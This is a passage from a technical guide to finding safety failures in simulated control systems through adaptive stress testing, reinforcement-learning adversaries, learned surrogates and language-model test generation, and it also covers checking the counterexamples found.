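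3. **Rollout.** Finish the run with disturbances chosen by a simple rule, such as drawing them from p.
4. **Backpropagation.** Use the total reward to update the averages along the path.

For the drone, the search might follow a branch with one light gust, add another, and then draw calm air for the third second. This run comes within 1 m, so with the tenfold penalty it earns −13.13. That is far better than the −31.07 for a calm run, so the search will return to this branch and soon try a third light gust.

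A gust can have any strength, but the tree can have only a limited number of branches at each point, so testers either allow only a few representative strengths or gradually add new ones drawn from p.

The second solution is deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network to choose a disturbance based on the current state. A trained network can produce disturbances for many starting states, whereas tree search has to start again for each one. Corso and colleagues add that many of these algorithms only need to reset the simulator and step it forward, and that they can handle simulators that are themselves random. However, the algorithms can need very many runs, and their training is sometimes brittle.

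### From aircraft to ships

AST's best-known early use was testing ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that instructs pilots when aircraft approach one another. The US Federal Aviation Administration was still developing the system and supplied prototypes for the tests. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes how the testers simulated encounters involving two or three aircraft and searched for the most likely near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. They also compared ACAS X with its predecessor, TCAS, and reported the results to the developers.

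The simulator contained models of sensors, aircraft and pilots, with too many random quantities to control one by one. The adversary therefore chose a seed for the simulator's random number generators at each step. The same seeds reproduce the same run, and every draw follows the simulator's own probabilities. However, neighboring seeds give unrelated disturbances, so the adversary cannot improve a good seed by changing it slightly. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) later applied the method to software that predicts an aircraft's path.

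Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, used AST on a ship's collision-avoidance system. Their adversary steers two other ships with up to five waypoints each, because controlling a ship's acceleration directly tends to produce jerky, aggressive courses. For each waypoint, the adversary chooses an angle of up to 30 degrees and a distance. A ship gets its next waypoint when it comes within 300 m of the current one.

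The rewards differ from those in standard AST. A collision gets a reward of zero, and a miss gets a penalty that grows with the final distance between the ships. During the run, the adversary gets more reward for small changes of course and for headings that lead to an interception. Neither of these two rewards is based on data about how ships move, so the collisions the adversary finds have fairly smooth courses but are not necessarily the most probable ones.

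The adversary also cannot observe everything in the simulator, which combines closed software components. The team therefore compared ordinary PPO with a recurrent version, whose network has a memory of earlier observations. They also tested soft actor-critic (SAC), which rewards an agent for varying its actions as well as for doing its task. They trained each algorithm five times, for 10 million decisions each time, and then counted collisions in 100 traffic situations.

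| Algorithm | Mean share of collisions | Lowest and highest | Mean training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent PPO | 66.8% | 64–69% | 5.4 days |
| PPO | 65.2% | 58–71% | 6.0 days |
| SAC | 51.8% | 43–57% | 7.1 days |

Memory made little difference to the average, with ordinary PPO and the recurrent version only 1.6 points apart. Ordinary PPO's best training run beat every recurrent run, but the recurrent version gave more consistent results.

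The system under test was an easy target. It was not trained and follows a simple rule of halving the throttle and turning right by a fixed angle when another ship comes too close. It can respond to only one ship at a time, a weakness the team knew about beforehand. The 100 test situations also appear to be the ones used in training, and there is no comparison with randomly placed waypoints, so the percentages do not show how much the learning contributed. A run contains at most 10 decisions, so each training took at least a million simulated runs, compared with a few hundred at most for the searches in the previous section.

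The most useful result came from making the ship turn left instead of right, which cut collisions caused by the existing adversary from 68 to 19 percent. After another 10 million decisions of training on both versions, the adversary reached 55 percent. A tester who had kept the old adversary would have thought the new ship far safer, because that adversary had learned to exploit right turns. The same can happen after someone retrains a controller, so the adversary needs retraining too.

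### An adversary trained on the robustness value

An adversary can also do without probabilities and simply try to make the robustness value negative. Yamagata, Liu and colleagues, in *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this for "always" requirements, whose robustness value is the minimum over the run. Writing ρⱼ for the value at step j, they use the smooth minimum given earlier, with k = 1:

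min ρⱼ ≈ −ln(e^(−ρ₁) + e^(−ρ₂) + … + e^(−ρ_T)).

To lower the left side, the adversary has to raise the sum on the right. Its reward at each step is therefore e^(−ρⱼ) − 1, where the −1 only adjusts the scale. If a requirement depends on what happens some seconds later, the method computes the reward after those seconds have passed.

In one experiment, the adversary controlled the throttle and brake of the first of five cars driving in a line, and the other four followed automatically. It had up to 200 runs to break a requirement. The team tried two learning algorithms as the adversary and repeated each search 100 times. One requirement was that the gap between the last two cars never exceed 40. Both algorithms broke it every time, usually within about three runs. The cross-entropy method, which repeatedly shifts its sampling distribution toward the worst inputs found, also broke it every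 time but needed a median of 29 runs. Random inputs never broke it. On the hardest requirement, the two learning algorithms succeeded in 24 and 36 of the 100 searches, and every other method failed each time.

These adversaries could see the positions of all five cars. When they could see only the robustness value, they had exactly the same success rates as random inputs on all five requirements. One requirement was so easy to break that random inputs typically broke it on the first run, while the adversaries that saw the positions needed four or five runs.

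A tester should check for two weaknesses in the reward. First, it is almost flat far from failure, where a robustness value of 3 gives −0.95 and a value of 10 gives −1.00. If the margin is in engine revolutions per minute, nearly every safe step gives −1, so the tester has to rescale the margin first. Second, the summed reward can be higher for a safe run than for a failing one. Ten steps at a robustness value of 0.1 total −0.95, while nine steps at 3 and one violation at −0.5 total about −7.9. The adversary may therefore learn to hold the system just inside the limit. A larger k makes this less likely.

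### Growing a tree of states

Robot planners search for a path from a starting position to a goal. A tester can use the same algorithms to look for a path to an unsafe state, with disturbances as the steering. The best-known planner of this kind is the rapidly exploring random tree (RRT). For the cart-pole with pushes from outside, one round works as follows:

1. Pick a random state, say a pole leaning 10 degrees to the right on a cart 1 unit from the center.
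2. Find the state in the tree that is closest to it.
3. Try several pushes from there and keep the one that leads nearest to the random state.
4. Add the resulting state to the tree, and stop if it is unsafe.

The random targets pull the tree into regions it has not reached, even if the robustness value doesn't indicate where the failure lies. The result depends on how the search measures which state is closest to a target. If it compares only the angles of two poles, it treats a falling pole and a rising pole at the same angle as close, even though a push can affect them very differently. The search may also keep trying to grow the tree toward states that the system can never reach. According to Corso and colleagues, one remedy is to make a state less likely to be selected each time an attempt to grow from it fails.

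Another tree method, Las Vegas tree search, tries long, extreme disturbances first and shorter, milder ones later. For the braking car from the previous section, it would quickly try a sensor that overestimates distance throughout the run.

Planners of this kind work only if something changes during the run. If the only uncertainty is the positions of fixed obstacles, the tree has nothing to branch on.

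### Changing the scene and keeping part of the run

Elimelech and colleagues solve this by planning at a higher level, which they call meta-planning. Each node in their search tree is a complete scene and the whole trajectory the controller produced in it. A branch is a change to the scene, such as moving an obstacle. The search ends when a change leads to a failing trajectory, and the sequence of changes that produced that scene does not matter.

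A change often affects only part of the run. If the tester moves an obstacle near the end of the track, the car drives exactly as before until its laser scanner picks up the difference. The method finds this moment by checking at each point of the old trajectory whether the scanner would return the same reading in the new scene. It keeps everything before the first mismatch and simulates only the rest. Checking the readings requires no physics simulation or calls to the controller, and sometimes simple geometry is enough.

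In 80 percent of cases, the best versions select the scene that came closest to a collision as the next one to change. Otherwise, they draw a random scene and select the most similar one in the tree. They then shift a random selection of the chosen scene's obstacles. This selection sometimes includes every obstacle, so the search can leave an unpromising area altogether.

The experiment used a car controller trained with SAC to follow a winding track without touching its edges or any of three round obstacles. The search could move only the obstacles. Each method made 20 attempts on each of three tracks of increasing length. The table gives the average number of tests until the first failure, followed by the number of control steps simulated.

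| Method | Short track | Medium track | Long track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 84 / 3,009 | 182 / 11,564 | 240 / 21,726 |
| Genetic algorithm | 96 / 3,457 | 193 / 12,586 | 211 / 19,357 |
| Bayesian optimization | 59 / 2,199 | 123 / 7,901 | 156 / 14,411 |
| Random tree, obstacles replaced anywhere | 117 / 3,731 | 135 / 7,192 | 195 / 14,547 |
| Random tree, obstacles shifted | 112 / 3,354 | 133 / 6,537 | 197 / 12,673 |
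| Tree that always extends the nearest miss | 78 / 2,509 | 115 / 5,503 | 143 / 10,372 |
| RRT, comparing scenes only | 57 / 1,766 | 96 / 4,703 | 110 / 7,518 |
| RRT, comparing scenes and trajectories | 72 / 2,397 | 88 / 4,524 | 120 / 8,250 |

On the long track, the RRT that compares only scenes needed about a third as much simulation as uniform sampling, mostly because it ran fewer tests. Reusing old trajectories also shortened the average test from about 91 control steps to 68, though it saved less on the short track. The version that also compares trajectories has to simulate each random scene it draws, and the extra simulation cancelled out its advantage.

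Averages of 20 attempts are rough. With uniform sampling, the standard deviation of the number of tests until the first failure is about equal to the mean, so the figure of 240 has a standard error of around 54. The random tree that replaces obstacles anywhere gets no information about where failures are, and its scenes are still uniform random draws, so it should not need fewer tests than uniform sampling. Yet it needed 39 percent more on the short track and 26 and 19 percent fewer on the other two. These differences are probably due to chance, and the genetic algorithm's poor result on the short track, 96 tests compared with 84, may be too. The best planner's lead is more convincing because it appears on all three tracks and is larger on the longer ones.

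Bayesian optimization might have done better with a more careful setup. It ran with default settings and treated the three obstacles as numbered, so each scene appeared in its search space six times, once for each order of the obstacles. Sorting the obstacles by distance along the track would remove the duplicates. Elimelech and colleagues expect other methods to perform best in other scenarios.

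They do not report whether another controller could have avoided the collisions. Even in a row across the track, the three obstacles leave a gap of at least 0.25 units, and the car is only 0.2 units wide. But the car turns slowly and sees only 2 units ahead, so it may not be able to reach some of the gaps.

### Where these searches go wrong

An adversary that earns rewards only for failures will use any disturbance the simulator allows, including implausible ones such as ships that chase the one under test. AST discourages this through p, so its results depend on how realistic p is. To simplify p, testers often treat disturbances at different steps as independent. Suppose a sensor has a 10 percent chance at each step of reading at the far end of its range. If the steps are independent, the probability that it stays there for 100 steps is 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so AST will avoid this case even though stuck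 sensors are an ordinary fault. The tester can instead let p depend on the previous disturbance, or add a fault that the adversary selects once for the whole run. Hard limits on the disturbances also help. For example, Sitorus and colleagues allow only waypoints that take a ship forward toward its destination.

Distance to a collision can be a misleading measure of how close a run is to failure. A car may be fully in control as it passes close to an obstacle, or about to swerve in the middle of an empty stretch. The closest distance to a collision can also jump if an obstacle moves slightly and the car passes it on the other side. The search therefore finds many scenes that look nearly unsafe but don't lead to a failure. In the car experiment, the tree that always extended the nearest miss needed 143 tests on the long track, while the RRT that spent a fifth of its rounds exploring needed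 110. An earlier version of the maritime method, which steered only one ship, found near-collisions but no collisions.

If a simulator cannot save and restore its state, the tester can still grow a search tree by replaying each branch from the start, provided that the simulator gives the same result every time. This is slow, because growing one branch of 100 steps, one step at a time, takes 5,050 simulated steps with replay and 100 without. An adversary trained by reinforcement learning avoids the replays, but it still needs useful observations, as the five-car experiment showed. Corso and colleagues describe Go-Explore, which combines the two approaches by first finding failures with tree search and then training a network to reproduce them reliably. One version needs only the history of disturbances, not the simulator's state.

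Like Bayesian optimization, an adversary tends to keep returning to the first fault it finds. Training several adversaries with different algorithms helps somewhat. In one of the maritime encounters, the recurrent PPO adversary caused a collision with one ship, while the other two adversaries caused a collision with the other ship. In another, only the SAC adversary caused a collision, by sending a slow ship on a wide course followed by a sharp turn. The tester can also withhold the reward for failures similar to earlier ones, but must then define similarity. For the drone, the wind sequences "light, light, light" and "strong, light" are different but may expose the same slow response.

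## Replacing simulations with learned models and language models

Every search described so far runs the simulator for each candidate it considers. At 30 seconds per run, a search can test fewer than 3,000 candidates a day. A learned surrogate can score 3,000 candidates in about half a minute, so the simulator is needed only to confirm the most promising ones. Language models can also save simulations, because they can often propose a good first test from the names of the inputs before any simulation has run.

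### What a surrogate can stand in for

In a simulated run, the controller and the physics together produce a trajectory, which either satisfies or violates the safety property. A surrogate can replace any of these parts.

| Part replaced | Example | What the surrogate computes |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | INDAGO | how likely a failure is, from the conditions alone |
| Controller | Synthify | the action, from one or a few linear formulas |
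| Dynamics | FReaK, FalConN | the system's next state, from its current state and input |
| Whole run | DreamTest | an imagined trajectory and its outcome, from the conditions |

INDAGO (Biagiola and Tonella, 2024) uses the episodes logged during the controller's training to fit a small neural network that predicts, from an episode's starting conditions, the likelihood of failure as a number between 0 and 1. It then searches for failures by taking a recorded failure and changing its starting conditions to raise this number. The network has little to learn from, since each episode provides only a single pass or fail. In a parking task where 24 numbers describe each test, the log held 5,099 episodes and only 132 failures.

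**The controller.** Large neural networks can be slow to run, so *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the network with a short program of linear formulas that imitates it. For the cart-pole, such a formula would multiply each of the four state variables by a constant and add the results. On eight control systems, their tool Synthify found a violation 12.8 times as fast as PSY-TaLiRo (also written Ψ-TaLiRo). With the same number of trials, its success rate was 83.5 percent higher.

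Synthify's search method probably accounts for much of its gain in success rate, since faster execution alone cannot raise the success rate when the number of trials is equal. The method targets one part of a joint requirement at a time, usually the most promising part and sometimes a random one. The time saved by replacing the controller with a faster substitute depends on the controller's share of each run's time. If that share is 20 percent, even an instantaneous substitute saves only 20 percent.

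**The dynamics.** FReaK tracks extra quantities computed from the system's state, chosen so that they evolve almost linearly. A solver can then find the input with the lowest robustness value in the linear model. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* presents FalConN, which fits nonlinear equations instead:

1. Run the system once with an input that jumps at random between its limits.
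2. Train a neural network to predict the state's rate of change, so that adding up the changes reproduces the recorded trajectory. This is a neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE.
3. Find a short formula that imitates the network.
4. Use the formula's exact slopes to compute an input that minimizes a smoothed robustness value.
5. Try this input on the real system. If it passes, add the new trajectory to the data and return to step 2.

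FalConN's test system was a magnet that a neural-network controller holds at a chosen height. The requirement, called NN, is that whenever the magnet is too far from the chosen height, it must settle near that height within two seconds. FalConN found a violation in all ten attempts, after three runs of the system on average. FReaK had needed 2 or 37 runs, depending on the input format.

The comparison is unequal, however, because FalConN could change the chosen height every 0.2 seconds. In one competition format the height may jump at most once every three seconds, and in the other it takes only three values in 40 seconds. FalConN's counterexamples change the height so often that the magnet cannot settle. Most of them are probably outside the uncertainty set that the other tools had to search, and perhaps no controller could prevent them.

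A false alarm from a surrogate uses one simulation of the original system, and methods like FalConN learn from the result. A failure that the surrogate misses is more serious, because tests it scores as safe are not simulated on the original system.

### How DreamTest imagines a run

INDAGO ignores most of the training log, which also records what the controller observed and did at each step. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DREAMTEST*, use these records to train a world model, which is a learned model that predicts how a situation develops step by step. Their tool needs no simulations beyond those already in the log. Given a candidate w, it works as follows:

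1. A network turns w into an internal state, a list of numbers that stands for the situation at the start.
2. The model predicts the controller's next action from this state. It uses a learned copy of the controller and never runs the real one.
3. It updates the state from the action and w, with a random component, so the same w can lead to different runs.
4. It predicts dₜ, the probability that the run ends at this step, and yₜ, the likelihood that a run ending here is a failure.
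5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the run has almost certainly ended or reaches the time limit.

The failure score of one imagined run is

s = d₁y₁ + (1 − d₁)d₂y₂ + (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)d₃y₃ + …

DreamTest weights each failure prediction by the probability that the run ends at that step, and assigns the remaining probability to the last step. It averages the score over several imagined runs.

For example, suppose an imagined run has three steps, with end probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5 at the first two and failure predictions of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.3. The weights are 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45, so the score is 0.02 + 0.405 + 0.135 = 0.56. Taking the highest prediction would give 0.9, although the run probably doesn't end at that step. The score is only for ranking tests. It is not a failure probability, partly because training deliberately shows the model more failures than occur in the log.

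Xu and colleagues tested DreamTest on three controllers trained by reinforcement learning. One parks a car among other cars, one keeps a humanoid upright, and one steers a car from camera images. They measured the value of imagining the run by comparing the full method with a simple classifier that used the same trained model's representation of w. They scored each ranking by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 if every failure ranks above every pass and equals the failure rate if the ranking is random.

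Without imagined runs, this measure fell from 0.393 to 0.177 for driving and from 0.156 to 0.121 for parking. It barely changed for the humanoid, from 0.210 to 0.205, probably because the starting pose largely determines whether the humanoid falls.

The imagined runs are inaccurate. After 30 steps, their average error in the driving task was 0.55 standard deviations, compared with 0.60 for always predicting the average training trajectory. But ranking roads by risk requires much less accuracy than simulation, since it only has to put risky roads above safe ones.

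#### New failures among 50 tests

Each method then proposed 50 tests, which the team ran in the simulator. The table gives the average number of new failures over ten repetitions. Each surrogate is an ensemble of ten models, paired with the search that worked best for it.

| Task | DreamTest | Best rival surrogate | Random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 14.5 | 11.2 | 0.5 |
| Humanoid | 21.5 | 17.6 | at most 4.0 |
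| Driving | 12.2 | 6.8 | less than 1 |

The lead is statistically significant for parking and driving but not for the humanoid (p = 0.10). The choice of search mattered at least as much as the surrogate. For driving, DreamTest found 12.2 new failures when it ranked 3,000 fresh roads and proposed the top ones, but 3.8 when it used a genetic algorithm. For parking, ranking found 6.6 new failures, while a hill climber that started from recorded failures found 14.5.

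Random testing found surprisingly few failures in the driving task. When the team reran roads from the training log, 12.8 percent failed, a rate that would give about six failures in 50 roads. The roads drawn for random testing must have been easier or the setup must have differed in some other way, so the comparison with random testing is less reliable for driving than for the other two tasks.

Whether DreamTest saves time depends on how fast the simulator runs. Training one model for parking takes about 20 minutes, so training ten in sequence takes about 200 minutes. If a parking run took one second, random testing could do 12,000 runs in that time and find about 170 failures at a failure rate of 1.4 percent. If a run took 30 seconds, it could do only 400 runs and would find about six failures. World models therefore make sense for slow simulators and physical tests, or when a tester will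 reuse the models many times.

### Outdated records and replayed failures

Xu and colleagues also identify two faults in how earlier studies evaluated surrogates. The first is that those studies treated the outcomes recorded in the training log as correct. A controller keeps changing during training, so conditions that made it fail halfway through may no longer make the final version fail. The team reran most of the logged conditions with the final controller.

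| Task | Conditions rerun | Changed outcomes | Failure became pass | Pass became failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 4,547 | 2.0% | 71 | 20 |
| Humanoid | 10,658 | 7.9% | 439 | 406 |
| Driving | 5,162 | 10.0% | 227 | 291 |

These percentages are small because most conditions passed both times, but results changed much more often among the recorded failures. At the recorded failure rates, about 60 percent of the parking and humanoid failures passed when rerun, as did nearly 40 percent of the driving failures. A surrogate that correctly predicted every recorded parking failure would therefore be wrong about most of them when those conditions were rerun.

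Some of these changes may be due to chance rather than training, because the team ran each condition only once and some outcomes are random. The humanoid had nearly equal numbers of changes in each direction, which would fit this explanation. DreamTest had the best average ranking with both the old and the new outcomes.

The second fault is that a search can get credit for failures it started with. INDAGO's searches start from recorded failures, and a recorded failure returned unchanged fails again and counts as a success. In the driving task, DreamTest's genetic algorithm produced an average of 36.8 failures in 50 tests, but 33.0 of these were exact copies from the log. The search found three times as many failures as ranking if copies are counted, but less than a third as many new ones.

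Xu and colleagues attribute this to DreamTest's accuracy. The model identified the dangerous region around a known bad road so precisely that the genetic algorithm kept searching there.

Replaying known failures is still a quick first step for a tester. About 40 percent of the recorded parking and humanoid failures and 60 percent of the driving failures still made the final controller fail. Ten replays should therefore find at least four counterexamples on average, without a surrogate. However, replays don't measure how well a search finds new failures.

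### Making variety part of the search

Xu and colleagues count a failure as new if any of its conditions differs from every recorded failure at the fourth decimal place, so fifty "new" failures could be one crash with tiny variations. Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025), in *The Pursuit of Diversity*, make variety a second objective alongside the likelihood of failure, whereas the methods in earlier sections push the search away from a fault after finding it.

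INDAGO-Nexus scores every candidate test on its likelihood of failure, as predicted by INDAGO's classifier, and on its distance from the tests already selected. An evolutionary algorithm keeps the candidates that no other candidate beats on both scores. The most successful versions of the tool then usually select the candidate at the "knee" of the trade-off, where a small gain in one score would mean a large loss in the other.

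The team grouped failing trajectories by similarity to count the distinct kinds of failure. In parking, INDAGO found a median of 14.5 failures of 5 kinds, while INDAGO-Nexus found 10 failures of 7 kinds. In driving, INDAGO found 3 kinds and INDAGO-Nexus found 5.5. For the humanoid, both tools typically found a single kind.

Bartlett and colleagues also report that their tool finds its first failure up to 67 percent sooner than INDAGO, but INDAGO's times look suspicious. Its median time is 150.5 in both the parking and humanoid tasks, and the middle half of the 50 runs spans 0.03 or less. A randomized search is unlikely to be this consistent, so the figure looks more like a fixed running time than the time to a first failure.

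The number of kinds of failure also depends on how finely the trajectories are grouped, so Xu and colleagues repeated their count with every number of groups from 2 to 40. DreamTest covered the most groups in most comparisons. The main exception was driving under the genetic algorithm, where it covered only 1.1 groups per run, compared with 4.8 under ranking. Even a good grouping describes how runs fail but doesn't explain why, since two cars may leave the road at the same bend for different reasons.

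Another approach stores a varied set of environments as it searches. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) tests robot controllers that act on camera images and written instructions. The method divides the controller's possible behaviors into cells and records the environment with the highest failure rate in each one. The search credits a new environment only for improving on its own cell's record, so many versions of the same failure count once. If none of the new environments improves on its cell's record, the search restarts from the environment recorded in another cell.

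### Asking a language model for the next test

Numerical searches receive a list of numbers and have no idea that one of them is the throttle. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues give this information to a language model and let it choose each test. In their tool, LLM-Falsifier, the prompt contains:

- the requirement as a formula
- the name and range of every input, and the names of the outputs
- the ten most recent tests, with their robustness values
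- the output at several moments of each of these runs
- the critical time of each run, and the output at that time

The critical time is the moment that determines the robustness value. For "the speed must stay at or below 120 for the first 20 seconds", it is when the car is fastest in that period. If a formula nests one time window inside another, the critical time is when the decisive reading occurs, not when the inner window starts. This gives the model the moment when a run came closest to failing. The model replies with one new test, the simulator runs it, and the result goes into the next prompt.

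In the speed-limit example, a test consists of seven throttle settings and three brake settings spread over 50 seconds. Full throttle without braking breaks the limit by only 0.2, so easing the throttle slightly can turn the failure into a pass. LLM-Falsifier found a failure with its first test in all ten searches, while random sampling found none in ten searches of up to 1,500 tests each. A smaller model whose reasoning the team could read wrote, "Need high throttle and low brake to exceed 120 speed."

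Most of this advantage came from the formula and the names. GPT-5 nano, a small model, needed about 25 tests on average when it was given only numbered inputs and robustness values, and it failed in one of the ten searches. With the formula and the names, it needed 1.4. Adding outputs and critical times helped with harder requirements. For example, one requirement limits the car's speed in the first eight seconds if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute, and the average fell from 51 tests with the names and formula to 9 with the full prompt. More information sometimes hurt. On one of the requirements for five cars in a line, all ten searches succeeded with the numbers-only prompt, but seven did with the full prompt.

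In the main comparison, LLM-Falsifier used GPT-5 mini and at most 100 simulations per search. It ranked first on 14 of 21 requirements, including two ties, against tools that could use up to 1,500 simulations. Tools were ranked by success rate, then by average number of simulations.

It did much worse on the magnet's settling requirement, NN, where it succeeded in one search out of ten, after 97 simulations. Random sampling succeeded in all ten with the larger budget, after 38.6 simulations on average. The budget explains little of this gap, because 100 random tests would find a failure about 93 percent of the time if each had a 1 in 38.6 chance of failing. Teams may describe the input signal differently, which makes the comparison inexact, but the names clearly provided little help, since the name "reference" does not indicate which sequence of heights will keep the magnet from settling.

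The tool also failed completely on four requirements. Two of these concern gear changes, where the robustness value has the flat regions described earlier.

On a variant of the magnet requirement, LLM-Falsifier found a violation with the first test in every search, while random sampling never found one. GPT-5 nano matched LLM-Falsifier's result without the formula or any names, which shows that a language model can beat random sampling without understanding the problem. The model may have chosen a regular pattern, such as the same value throughout, which random sampling almost never produces. A tester could try a few such patterns by hand.

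#### Could the model have seen the benchmarks?

The car benchmark dates from 2015, and the competition has published reports since 2017, so the models, formulas and signal names were public long before GPT-5 mini. Hints about the answers have also been published. *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) lists the hand-written search goals of a tool called ATheNA. For the speed limit, the goal is to keep the throttle high and the brake low.

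Giving the model the signals' names cannot distinguish reasoning from memory, because names like "throttle" and "brake" help a model infer the physics but may also identify the benchmark. Some results are evidence against detailed recall. For one of the gear requirements, the published hint includes throttle settings of about 35, 0 and 50 percent and a strong brake, yet LLM-Falsifier failed in all ten searches. On the engine-speed requirements it typically needed three to five tests, so it did not simply recite a known answer. Choosing full throttle to break a speed limit also requires no memory of a benchmark. Memory therefore probably does not explain most of the wins, though it may have contributed to some.

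A better experiment would change the thresholds and input ranges, or use an unpublished system. The competition's five synthetic benchmarks, introduced in 2025, would also help because their output names, b, b₁ and b₂, reveal nothing about the system. LLM-Falsifier's evaluation used an input format that does not include these benchmarks. A tester with a new controller has less reason to worry that the language model has memorized the system, but should expect somewhat less help than the public benchmarks suggest.

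### Results of the 2026 competition

The ARCH-COMP competition compares tools more broadly. According to Khandait and colleagues, each tool searches for a violation of each requirement ten times, with at most 1,500 simulations per search. Teams run the tools on their own computers. They choose the shape of the input signals in one input format, while the rules prescribe it in the other.

Two of the eight tools were new in 2026. GLLMPro asks GPT-5 for up to eight tests at a time and discards duplicates and invalid inputs before simulation. CRLFal trains an adversary by reinforcement learning and rewards it at each step for its contribution to a violation. The other six were:

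- ARIsTEO, which searches a fitted approximation of the system and refines it after false alarms
- ATheNA, which combines the robustness value with hand-written goals
- FalCAuN, which learns a finite-state model of the system
- FlexiFal, which fits a decision tree to the robustness values
- ForeSee, which deals with differences in scale between parts of a formula
- Ψ-TaLiRo, which entered unchanged results from 2025, using conjunctive Bayesian optimization

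The table shows some of the results with prescribed inputs. Each cell gives the number of successful searches out of ten, then the average number of simulations in those searches.

| Requirement | Random | CRLFal | ForeSee | GLLMPro | Ψ-TaLiRo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car: speed limit | 0 | 10 / 31 | 8 / 473 | 10 / 1 | 5 / 1,132 |
| Car: speed limit at low engine speed | 10 / 157 | 10 / 34 | 10 / 108 | 10 / 31 | 10 / 305 |
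| Car: stay in fourth gear after shifting | 10 / 48 | 10 / 23 | 10 / 40 | 10 / 161 | 10 / 37 |
| Five cars: gap requirement CC5 | 10 / 37 | 10 / 5 | 10 / 52 | 7 / 251 | 10 / 32 |
| Magnet: settle within two seconds (NN) | 10 / 277 | no result | 10 / 127 | 10 / 158 | 10 / 76 |

GLLMPro shows the same pattern as LLM-Falsifier. No other method beat it when the input names suggested the answer, but it did worse than random sampling on the gear and gap requirements. It beat random sampling on the magnet, and when the magnet's tolerance was looser, it succeeded in all ten searches, while ForeSee succeeded in five and Ψ-TaLiRo in none. Language models can therefore help with a neural-network controller when given more than 100 simulations.

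CRLFal did very well on the car and the line of cars with at most 100 simulations per search, but it has no results for the magnet.

Khandait and colleagues do not name a best tool. The tools required different amounts of preparation, and not all of them attempted every requirement. ATheNA's developers examined each system to write its search goals, and FlexiFal's developers set its training data size by trial and error. Ψ-TaLiRo divided one budget of 1,500 simulations among all of a system's requirements. The averages also leave out unsuccessful searches, so a tool that succeeds once, quickly, can have a better average than one that succeeds every time.

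FReaK, the strongest tool of 2025, did not take part in 2026. Its absence matters most for a steam condenser controlled by a recurrent neural network. In 2025, FReaK found violations of the condenser's pressure requirement in all ten searches, after 45 simulations on average. No tool found a violation in 2026, so someone who saw only that year's results might think the condenser is safe.

#### How much of this concerns reinforcement learning?

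Only the magnet and the steam condenser have neural-network controllers, and they account for 4 of the competition's 30 requirements. The magnet's controller is of a standard type whose network learns to predict the magnet's motion from recorded data, without a reward. The competition report does not describe the condenser's controller as trained by reinforcement learning either. The synthetic benchmarks are learned models of whole systems, with no separate controller.

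The results are still useful for comparing searches over input signals that change during a run. They are much less informative about controllers that act on camera images, or about tests that vary only the starting conditions. The parking, humanoid and driving experiments are better evidence for those cases, although they cover only three controllers.

### Choosing a tool

The choice depends mainly on how long a run takes, what the training log contains and what varies in the test. A sensible order is:

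1. Rerun the failures from the training log with the final controller. If the log does not record the conditions of each episode, start recording them before the next training.
2. Try a few simple patterns, such as every input at its lowest, middle or highest value, and ask a language model for 10 to 20 tests. Give it the real names and units, the formula and the critical times. GPT-5 mini took about 82 seconds per test on the car benchmark, so this is a poor way to spend time if a simulation takes one second. GPT-5 mini dates from 2025, and current models may well do better on requirements where it failed.
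3. If runs are fast, continue with random tests or one of the searches from the previous two sections. Training a surrogate would probably take longer than it saves.
4. If runs take tens of seconds or more and the log contains at least a hundred or so failures, train a classifier. It takes less than 10 minutes. Train a world model if the outcome depends on a long interaction with the surroundings, as in driving. First rerun a sample of the log with the final controller to see how many outcomes have changed.
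5. If an input signal varies throughout the run and the system has few state variables, try a tool that fits equations to the dynamics. FReaK's results on the car show that this can work even with gear changes, while FalConN does not yet handle systems that switch between modes.
6. If the controller itself takes up most of the running time, replace it with a simpler program and repeat every failure with the original.

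Whichever tool is used first, part of the budget should go to a second tool of a different kind, in addition to the share reserved for random tests. A surrogate that misses certain failures will keep steering the search away from them, so running more tests chosen by that surrogate will not reveal them.

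## Checking a counterexample and retraining the controller

A search gives the tester a list of conditions, each with a negative robustness value. Some of these failures may come from a bug in the search code or a flaw in the simulator, and a controller retrained on those would learn to avoid problems that the physical machine does not have. The tester should check each failure before using it, starting with the quickest checks and ending with tests on the physical machine.

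### Replaying and confirming the failure

The tester first reruns each condition with the final controller, because later training may have removed a weakness that an earlier version had. The rerun must use the recorded random seed and the same way of choosing actions. Many controllers choose actions partly at random during training, and a tester who leaves this randomness on in only one of the two runs is comparing two different controllers. Wang, Nair and Althoff (2020) switch it off for both falsification and evaluation in *Falsification-Based Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*.

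The replay should match the original trajectory step by step. If it doesn't, something other than the seeded random numbers is affecting the run, and software engineers call such a test flaky. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) gives the example of a mobile robot whose neural network takes slightly longer on some steps than on others, while messages between its programs arrive with varying delays, so the same test can pass once and fail the next time. According to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), Osikowicz and colleagues found that a third of the driving scenarios they ran in the simulator CARLA were potentially flaky, for reasons that include bugs and the rendering engine.

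A flaky failure may still be real. If a condition fails in 3 of 30 reruns, its failure probability is roughly 10 percent, and the specification must state whether that is acceptable. But *SensoDat* (2024) notes that the test code alone can make a test flaky, in which case the failure doesn't indicate a fault in the system.

Next, the tester confirms the violation with a short program that is separate from the search code and written from the English requirement. The program reads the saved trajectory and checks whether it breaks the rule. It should also check that w lies inside W, that every disturbance stays within its limits and that the starting state is safe. This check would catch the error in the lander formula described earlier, which gives a perfect landing a value of −4.5. For narrow violations, the tester should also halve the simulator's time step and rerun the test. If a value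 of −0.001 becomes +0.002, the failure was a numerical error.

### Testing nearby conditions

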